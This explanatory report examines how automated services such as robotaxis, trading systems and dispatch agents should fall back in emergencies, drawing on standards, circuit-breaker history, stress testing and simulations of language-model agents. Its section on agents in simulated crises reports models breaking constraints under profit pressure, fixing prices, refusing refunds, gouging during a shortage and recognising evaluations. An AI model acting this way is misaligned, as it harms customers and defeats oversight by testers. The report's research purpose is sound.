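| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A collision with a deer disables critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

In the last case the automated system has failed, even if stopping in the lane was its best remaining option. Smith's minimum standard would require a car to stop outside the active lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle made this impossible.

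Without such a floor, he argues, the definition of level 4 is circular. If a system's minimal risk condition is whatever it can achieve, then a system that can only stop in its own lane always succeeds and counts as level 4. Yet a car that stops in its lane when the driver fails to take over has long been the standard example of level 3.

Smith acknowledges that the line between the automated system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. J3016 also describes technology without imposing requirements. A floor would change which cars companies could label level 4, but regulators would still have to make it binding. And a car that leaves the traffic lanes can still block fire engines, which sometimes use the shoulder to get past a jam.

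### The standard and the new UN rules in 2026

The 2021 edition of J3016 still appears to be in force. The entry *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* in the catalog of DIN, the German standards institute, lists a committee draft to replace the international version. Smith expects the term may change to "mitigated risk condition", which he considers unfortunate.

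UN negotiators have already used that wording for driverless cars. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for these cars in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on July 30 for one of the regulations, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months of the notice.

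The rules don't clearly provide Smith's floor. Proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says the requirements do not fix where a car must end up, and gives stopping in the lane as one possibility. In April, SAE International pointed out that companies would not have to report a car that reached the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). A separate provision covers unreasonable disruption to traffic. Britain's proposed guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), says that slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn would not violate this provision. A car that blocks a street for 40 minutes is much more likely to violate it.

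*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows an operator in the car or at a remote location to request that a stopped car move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, the car could clear a 50-meter stretch of road in 30 seconds. But a remote operator has to be free to make the request, so the car also needs a way to choose a good stopping place by itself.

### Trading halts in the United States

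Stock exchanges have the longest experience of stopping automated optimizers, although a trading halt stops human traders too. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. The next year the industry introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large fall, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020). A presidential committee had recommended them as a "time-out" for traders to evaluate the situation and buyers to come forward (BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*).

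Before 2020, the circuit breakers stopped the market on only one day, October 27, 1997, when the Dow fell 7.2%. The triggers were fixed at falls of 350 and 550 points, and the index had risen so far that 350 points was only about 4.5% of its value. The triggers had therefore become much more sensitive without anyone deciding that they should. Regulators then replaced the points with percentages.

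In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow was down about 9% at its lowest point, most of it within minutes, but the lowest threshold for halting trading across the market was 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the steepest drop came shortly afterward. However, an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. This is only one case, but it suggests that even a very short pause can interrupt a cycle in which programs keep reacting to one another's sales.

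Regulators responded by limiting sudden price changes in individual stocks and lowering the thresholds for market-wide trading halts. The new thresholds took effect in 2013 and apply to declines from the previous day's close in the S&P 500, a broader index than the one used before.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
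| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A 7% fall in the index halts trading for 15 minutes, after which trading resumes without anyone having to decide that conditions are normal. The 7% threshold can halt trading only once a day, so another halt requires the total fall to reach 13%.

As the coronavirus spread in March 2020, the 7% threshold stopped trading four times in eight trading days.

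| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below its level at the halt. The halts may still have worked, since they were meant to give people time to think and the news about the virus was bad. Without them, prices might have fallen further or recovered sooner.

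### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A public threshold may encourage the behavior it is supposed to prevent. Traders who fear that they will be unable to sell during a halt may sell earlier, which pushes the price toward the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. After the March halts, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy raised the possibility that traders might instead avoid placing orders that would trigger a halt.

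China provides the most dramatic evidence for the magnet effect. After Chinese shares lost $5 trillion in value in 2015, the authorities introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The breaker closed the market on its first day, January 4, 2016, and again on January 7, less than half an hour after the opening. The authorities withdrew it after four days.

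China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. Once trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who hesitated risked being unable to sell until the next day. In the United States the first two thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second stops trading for only another 15 minutes. China's failure is therefore better evidence against its particular thresholds than against halts in general. Prices were also falling for other reasons, so some of the selling would have happened anyway.

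In *Circuit breakers as strange attractors*, Klement uses 2023 research to argue that an exchange with a circuit breaker is likely to hit the threshold more often than it would without one. He compares the halt to a hiding place that people look for when they panic.

The World Federation of Exchanges found the opposite in detailed trading data from March 2020. Traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, and on average selling pressure eased after trading resumed. The federation represents exchanges, many of which operate circuit breakers, so it has an interest in this result. Reduced trading also doesn't necessarily mean the market is calm, because if buyers withdraw too, a few sales can push the price down a long way.

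*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports mixed effects from the same four halts. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped stabilize the market. It compares changes in trading around the halts with changes in a comparison group, but a good comparison group is hard to find because a market-wide halt stops every US stock at once.

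The March halts are also poor tests of the magnet effect. Three of them came within five minutes of the opening, so there was almost no regular trading in which people could have rushed to sell. Stock futures have their own 5% limit overnight, and on March 16 prices had reached it before the market opened. Some of the selling that morning may have come from people the overnight limit had held back. Studies of individual stocks and futures cover more cases, but their results conflict, partly because exchanges have different rules. The evidence supports setting thresholds far apart and keeping halts short, but it does not settle whether thresholds attract selling.

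### Four responses and who bears the harm

A service can respond to an alarm by stopping, freezing at its last normal setting, switching to a simple rule or continuing with limits.

| Response | Example | Harmed by a false alarm | Harmed by a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robotaxi company suspends its service | Passengers, and the company | People waiting for ambulances behind stalled cars |
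| Freeze | A ride-hailing app holds its fares at their last normal level | Riders who would pay more for a faster pickup, and drivers | Riders who cannot afford to leave |
| Simple rule | A navigation app keeps everyone on main roads | Drivers, who lose time | Drivers sent toward a fire, and residents trying to get out |
| Continue with limits | A delivery app stops offering trips through underpasses | A few couriers and customers | Couriers sent into floodwater |

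A company notices the effects of a false alarm immediately, in lost sales and complaints, but the harm from a missed alarm often falls on people who are not its customers. Without outside pressure, a company therefore has a reason to set its alarm threshold too high, especially if the response is expensive.

If a company misses the alarm, it never starts its response, so it makes no difference which response it prepared. Limits that apply all the time can still help because they don't depend on an alarm. An app that never sends more than 50 extra cars an hour down a small road would reduce the damage from an undetected closure, but it would also make some trips slower on ordinary days.

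Freezing a system at its last setting works only if that setting was normal. If the alarm comes 20 minutes late, a fare formula may already have doubled the price, so the company should go back to a fare from before the emergency. A frozen map would be worse, since it would keep showing newly closed roads as open.

Because most early alarms are likely to be false, a company needs to know when a stronger response becomes worthwhile. Suppose that stopping a service prevents 100 units of harm in a real emergency but causes 20 in a false alarm, while limits prevent 60 and cause 1. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, the expected benefits are:

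stopping = 100p − 20(1 − p)

limits = 60p − (1 − p)

At a probability of 9%, stopping does more harm than good, with a net result of about −9, while limits give a benefit of about 4.5. Stopping becomes the better choice when the probability rises above roughly 32%. These figures are based on the assumption that stopping is possible and does less damage than the emergency.

### Trading can pause but an evacuation cannot

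An investor who cannot sell for 15 minutes may lose money, but still owns the shares. In the same time, a fire advancing at 4 km an hour would move a kilometer closer to a family waiting to leave, and may cut off their only way out.

J3016's minimal risk condition has the same weakness, because it requires the car to stop. That makes sense when the main danger is a collision. For a robotaxi with passengers on a burning hillside, the shoulder may be the most dangerous place to stop. If the car can still drive safely, it should continue with limits, such as a lower speed and using only roads officials have confirmed are open.

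Stock exchanges are also easier to halt together than navigation apps. Every US exchange follows the same index, the S&P 500, and halts at the same moment, so traders cannot move to another exchange. If one navigation app stopped giving directions in a wildfire, its users would switch to a competitor or drive from memory. Wildfires also have no single measure that everyone accepts as the trigger for a halt.

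A service can still pause some of its functions while people keep moving. A ride-hailing company can suspend surge pricing without suspending rides, and a social network can pause resharing without taking down evacuation notices. For guiding people as they move, a simple rule is a better fallback than a halt. In the simulated Berkeley evacuation, losing the data connection after six minutes removed the benefit of guidance. A navigation app could store official evacuation routes on each phone in advance, so that drivers would still have directions if the connection failed. But stored routes could be out of date by the time a fire started, so the app would need to warn drivers that it could not confirm the roads were open.

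## Simulations, training methods and exercises for disasters

A fallback mode may go unused for years, so normal operation provides little evidence of whether it will work. Software that learns from past records has a similar problem, because those records contain few or no disasters. Engineers can add artificial disasters, but the system may then learn to handle only the ones they included.

Practice on ordinary tasks can make a system more dangerous. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested robots in 91 household scenes that contained a hazard. Some of the models that control robots directly did little harm but completed few tasks. Further training on demonstrations without hazards made these models better at safe tasks, but they also carried out more hazardous ones.

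### Training for events that seldom happen

A simulator can vary the wind, the time of day, road closures and other conditions between runs. *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that directs firefighting aircraft in a simulation of the January 2025 Palisades fire. At each step the agent observes the fire and the fleet, chooses an action and receives a reward based on the change in damage. The study analyzes a fire that starts near the north of the town and goes undetected for an hour. An agent trained only on this scenario might learn that fires always come from the north.

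Varying the starting point would prevent that, but the agent could still learn to treat every emergency as a fire. A better safeguard is to keep an entire kind of disaster out of training and use it as a test. If a system trains on fires, floods and blackouts but handles a chemical leak badly, it has probably learned only how to respond to those three disasters.

Engineers can also replay real disasters. *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness* (2025) uses 14 large California wildfires from 2020, nine for training and reference and five for evaluation. Separating the data by fire matters because two days of the same fire may be so alike that training on one makes a test on the other too easy. In one replay, a language model increased its staffing forecast as a fire moved toward populated areas, even though the fire was becoming less intense. But all 14 fires burned in one state within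 about three months, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would perform in a winter fire or a flood. Engineers can change the names, dates and locations in a replay to make it harder for a language model to rely on what it has read about a famous disaster.

Generated scenarios can combine events that have never occurred together, such as an earthquake during a marathon. A language model could write thousands of them for little money, but it may repeat itself in ways its users don't notice. If every generated emergency began with a police message, a system trained on them might learn to wait for one. Engineers should use a different generator to write the test scenarios and ask emergency staff to add more.

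Finally, training can reward a system for raising an alarm or handing over to a person. HiL-Bench similarly rewarded useful questions and penalized irrelevant ones. If every unusual event in training is an emergency, the system will learn to raise an alarm at anything unusual, so training also needs to include parades, concerts and roadworks, with a penalty for false alarms. The reward should depend on whether people in the simulation were in danger, so that a correct alarm about a gas leak counts even if nobody listed gas leaks as a hazard.

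The share of emergencies in training also matters. Suppose a signal is 20 times as likely in an emergency as in an ordinary hour, and r is the share of hours that are emergencies:

probability of an emergency after the signal = 20r ÷ (20r + 1 − r)

A warning signal that indicates a 95% chance of an emergency in training, where half the hours are emergencies, would indicate only a 2% chance in real use if one hour in 1,000 is an emergency. A system that kept the odds from its training would raise far too many alarms, so engineers have to correct for the real rate before they put it into service.

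*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested whether instructions about quitting could make language models safer without further training. Across 12 models and 144 high-stakes scenarios, the instructions improved safety with little loss in task performance. This method doesn't require a list of possible disasters, but it works only where quitting is safe. An agent that quits while directing an evacuation could leave people with no guidance.

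### Hidden changes in DARPA's SAIL-ON program

In 2019 the US military's research agency, DARPA, invited proposals for its SAIL-ON program (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Evaluators inserted unannounced changes into games and other tasks. The program defined a novelty as a situation that violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world, according to *NovPhy* (2023). *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) says the changes could involve objects, other agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals or events.

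One of the tasks was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that played trials of 100 games against three simpler programs. At some point in each trial, an independent evaluator changed the game and kept the change for the remaining games. The evaluator did not tell the researchers what kinds of changes to expect, so they could not train the agent for a known list of changes.

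The evaluator scored detection and recovery separately. A detection counted only if the agent noticed the change without first giving a false alarm. The recovery score depended on how many games the agent won afterward. The table shows some of the results.

| Hidden change | Trials with a correct detection | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| Values such as rents (easy) | 90% | 70% |
| Positions and color groups of properties (hard) | 32% | 82% |
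| New classes of objects or actions (hard) | 48% | 29% |

In the hard layout test, the agent won more often than in unchanged games, although it detected only a third of the changes. In the hard test with new classes, it detected more changes but won barely more than the 25% expected from four equal players. One likely reason is that the agent calculated with some values, such as rents, that it read directly from the game. It could therefore adapt to some changes without reporting them, but detecting a new kind of action did not give it a way to respond. A company that tested only whether its system detects changes could overestimate or underestimate how well the system handles them.

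AI models have since become much better at learning unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by putting a model in environments whose rules it has to work out for itself. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. But neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the Monopoly trials measured whether a system sets its goal aside when it should. In the Monopoly trials, the agent's goal was still to bankrupt the other players, however strange the board became.

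### Searching for likely failures

Random simulations may run for a long time without producing a rare failure. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to look for one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers build a simulator that contains the system and its surroundings.
2. The search program controls the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the way other people drive.
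3. It earns a reward for causing a failure or coming close to one, and a larger reward if the disturbances are likely.
4. It repeats the simulation many times, concentrating on the most promising sequences.

The third step matters because almost any system fails if enough unlikely events happen. If the events in a sequence are independent, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of their probabilities. Ten events with a probability of 0.5 each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all occurring, compared with 1 in 10 billion if each has a probability of 0.1.

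Lee and colleagues used a program that searches for failures to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 among three. The encounters started in dangerous positions and the program searched for ways to cause failures, so these figures are not accident rates.

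In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. The pilot, now below the other plane, then started to climb. In several encounters among three aircraft, all of them received the same instruction and drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The system coordinated aircraft in pairs, and with three aircraft the messages could conflict. The developers already knew about this problem, so the search's finding it is good evidence that the method can find real faults. The problem is also an example of correlated action, which a test with only one aircraft would have missed.

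A robotaxi company could let a search program control which simulated traffic signals go dark, how slowly staff answer and where ambulances need to go. The program would search for failures, defined as a car blocking an ambulance for more than a minute. But it can use only disturbances that engineers have put into the simulator, and it relies on their estimates of how likely events are, so it may miss a failure even if it finds none. Lee and colleagues judged some of the aggressive flying in their results to be even rarer than their model predicted.

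### Breaking parts of a live service

Chaos engineering tests a real service, rather than a model of it, by deliberately breaking or slowing a component and checking whether the rest keeps working. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), from the streaming company Netflix, describes Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down the company's virtual servers, and larger exercises that simulate the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud.

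Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, explain how Netflix made these tests safer. Engineers might test whether people can still watch videos if the service that remembers their place in a film fails. The software randomly assigns 1% of users to experience the failure and another 1% to a comparison group. It compares how many videos start successfully in each group, and stops the test early if the failure is hurting users too much. Experiments running at the same time can together affect no more than 5% of a region's traffic.

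One test added a delay of about 900 milliseconds to a component. Requests waiting for it to respond took up all the available capacity, so the software began to reject new ones and gave users a simpler default response. The fix was to shorten the timeout. Robotaxis that wait for remote assistance can cause a similar backlog.

Netflix's engineers also found that passing a test for one kind of failure may not show that a system can handle another, even in the same component. They had made one service return errors, and the wider system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other software used to find them, which the engineers had not tested.

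Netflix runs its experiments on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when engineers are available to deal with problems. That is sensible for a live test, but the San Francisco blackout happened on a Saturday, and the backlog built up in the evening. A company also needs to know how its weekend staff would manage.

Robotaxi companies cannot copy this method directly, because cutting off remote assistance to 1% of a fleet could leave stopped cars blocking an ambulance, whereas a failed experiment at Netflix might interrupt a film. The companies could cut the connection to cars on a closed track, or delay replies to parked cars. On public roads, they could test the staff's alert with simulated requests, without changing how any car drives.

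### Language-model agents in a simulated crisis

Companies may increasingly use agents built on language models for pricing and dispatch, and these agents can read a storm warning or a police message. No published test appears to compare how such an agent, given an ordinary pricing or dispatch goal, behaves in an emergency and in an equally large but harmless surge in demand. The closest work is on supply chains.

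In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) simulated a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory. The same language model ran all four companies as separate agents, with the goal of minimizing the chain's total cost. On day 11, the agents received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the importer's port. On day 15, an update raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%, and on day 16 they learned whether the port would close for three days. The researchers compared these runs with runs that had no advance warning.

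The port normally brought in four units a day, so the expected shortage under the first warning was 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. A simple rule under which only the importer stocked up, by half the expected shortage, reduced costs by about 1%. The table compares the agents' extra orders with those of a chain whose importer stocked up by the full expected shortage.

| Model | Extra orders when the storm turned toward the port | Cost of having the warning, as a share of the chain's normal cost |
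|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times | 3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | 16% |

The cost increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance, but costs rose for both Claude models in all ten sets of demand. On average, the warning did not help any of the models even when the port closed. With Sonnet 5.5, the wholesaler's extra orders drained the importer's stock, and the importer ordered more during the closure even though nothing could arrive. The experiment used one prompt and low reasoning effort, so other settings might produce better results.

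Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also found harmful stockpiling in *ShortageSim*, their simulation of drug shortages, where early official alerts led buyers to stock up and made the shortages harder to resolve. A company should therefore test its agents on false alarms as well as real disasters. But the agents in the typhoon experiment never had to question their objective, because minimizing supply chain costs was as reasonable in the storm as before it.

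Other tests suggest that an agent may notice a problem without correcting it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), GPT-6 Astra managed a produce buyer's orders. After seven days without broccoli, it recorded the shortage in its notes but kept ordering too little, and it was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that managed a simulated investment portfolio, first to minimize emissions and later to maximize profit. After a long first phase, most models identified the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already owned. A dispatch agent with the same weakness might stop sending couriers into a storm but fail to call back those already out.

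Agents can also be slow to abandon what worked before. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed customer demand without warning in a simulated auction market. The agents that had learned fastest before the change were typically the slowest to revise their beliefs afterward.

Pressure to meet a target is a separate risk. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found that 12 models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates from 0% to 62.8%, and most did so in at least a quarter of cases. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 models ran a simulated vending-machine business for profit. Nobody told them to cut corners or forbade it, and some fixed prices with competitors or refused refunds. TechRadar's *Claude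 surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that when a rival machine ran out of Kit Kats, Claude raised its own price for them by 75%. The same response to a shortage of rides during an attack would raise fares for people trying to escape.

### A test with a matched harmless surge

A better test could give an agent control of fares and driver bonuses at a simulated ride-hailing company, with the goal of increasing completed rides and revenue. The agent could also hold fares at their normal level, stop sending drivers to an area or call a duty manager. Each run would start with the same ordinary evening. At 10 p.m., a concert would end in one version and an attack would occur in another. Both versions would have the same ride requests each minute, and only the messages from riders, drivers and the police would differ. In a third version, early reports of gunfire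 would turn out to have been caused by fireworks.

*ManagerBench* (2025) uses a similar control. In its scenarios, the option that achieves a business goal risks harm to people, and in a parallel set it risks harm only to objects. Many models chose the option that was harmful to people, while others protected the objects too much. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also pairs tasks, such as a harmless file copy and an order to delete a user's whole working folder.

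The ride-hailing test needs both versions because an agent could do well in emergencies by freezing fares every time demand rises. A simple score would add the share of attacks it handled correctly to the share of concerts it left alone, then subtract 100%:

| Invented agent | Attacks handled correctly | Concerts left alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always freezes fares | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Never freezes fares | 0% | 100% | 0% |
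| Reads the messages | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Researchers should also record how long the agent took to respond, whether it had already sent drivers toward the attack, and whether it returned to normal afterward. They could include an emergency that was not in its training, such as a gas leak, to check that it had not learned only about attacks.

Testing an optimizing system in a simulated disaster would need many runs. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) simulated a fire at a supplier's plant and measured how much the companies' orders varied. In one set of runs, the fire seemed to multiply this variation about sixfold at the factory when GPT-6 Luna managed the orders. In another, it made almost no difference. The simulation had also counted some failed connections to the models as decisions to order nothing. Researchers would need about 200 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting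 a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%.

*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) adds that researchers should check that simulated sellers respond to their incentives. If an agent never tried to increase revenue on ordinary evenings, researchers would learn little from seeing it keep fares low during an attack.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. According to TechRadar, Claude indicated that it knew the vending business was simulated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on the model's safety tests, found more signs that the model recognized evaluations than in earlier models. Researchers could hide a few emergencies among hundreds of ordinary evenings and compare runs where the agent's reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. This comparison would miss an agent that recognized the test without writing it down.

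### Exercises with emergency services

Even a realistic simulation cannot show whether a dispatcher and a robotaxi company can work together under pressure. In its February 2026 filing, SFMTA asked California to require joint exercises when public agencies request them. These would include tabletop exercises, in which the people in charge talk through an invented emergency, and on-road exercises with real vehicles. The city wanted the requirements to grow with a company's fleet and service area, and it wanted companies to update their emergency plans as they expand.

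A tabletop exercise could reveal that nobody knows who can suspend a robotaxi service, but it would not show whether a stalled car moves when told to. An on-road drill could measure how long the company takes to answer its hotline and how long it takes to tell its cars to avoid an area, both of which California's new rules limit. It could also measure how long the street stays blocked, which the rules do not limit.

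A drill with ten cars could not have produced the backlog of requests that staff faced in December 2025, when 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area. Waymo could add simulated requests from the rest of its fleet to a small drill, so that staff face a full queue while firefighters deal with a few real cars. It could increase the number of simulated requests whenever it adds cars.

Driverless cars have an advantage over human drivers in disaster drills. Lohn notes that a company cannot test every human operator in depth, but that the differences between people give some protection against all of them failing in the same way. When cars run identical software, a fault that a drill reveals in one car probably affects the whole fleet, but a single repair can also fix the whole fleet.

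The stoppage data the city has asked for would also help, because planners often base tabletop exercises on real events. These records could show, for example, whether a company's depot is too close to a fire station. The filing mentions earthquakes, gas leaks and blocked evacuation routes as well as blackouts, so a drill that only repeated December's events would be too narrow.

Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that federal performance standards should test exceptional situations too. Manufacturers would have to show what a car does when its confidence drops or a police officer's signals conflict with a traffic light. But if regulators published every scenario, companies could prepare for little else. Regulators could instead publish the standard and keep some scenarios secret, as the SAIL-ON evaluators did.

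It is unclear whether San Francisco and the robotaxi companies have held a joint exercise since the filing, or what they learned from one if they did. The city says companies cooperate most when they are waiting for a permit decision. Regulators could therefore require a successful drill before each large fleet expansion.
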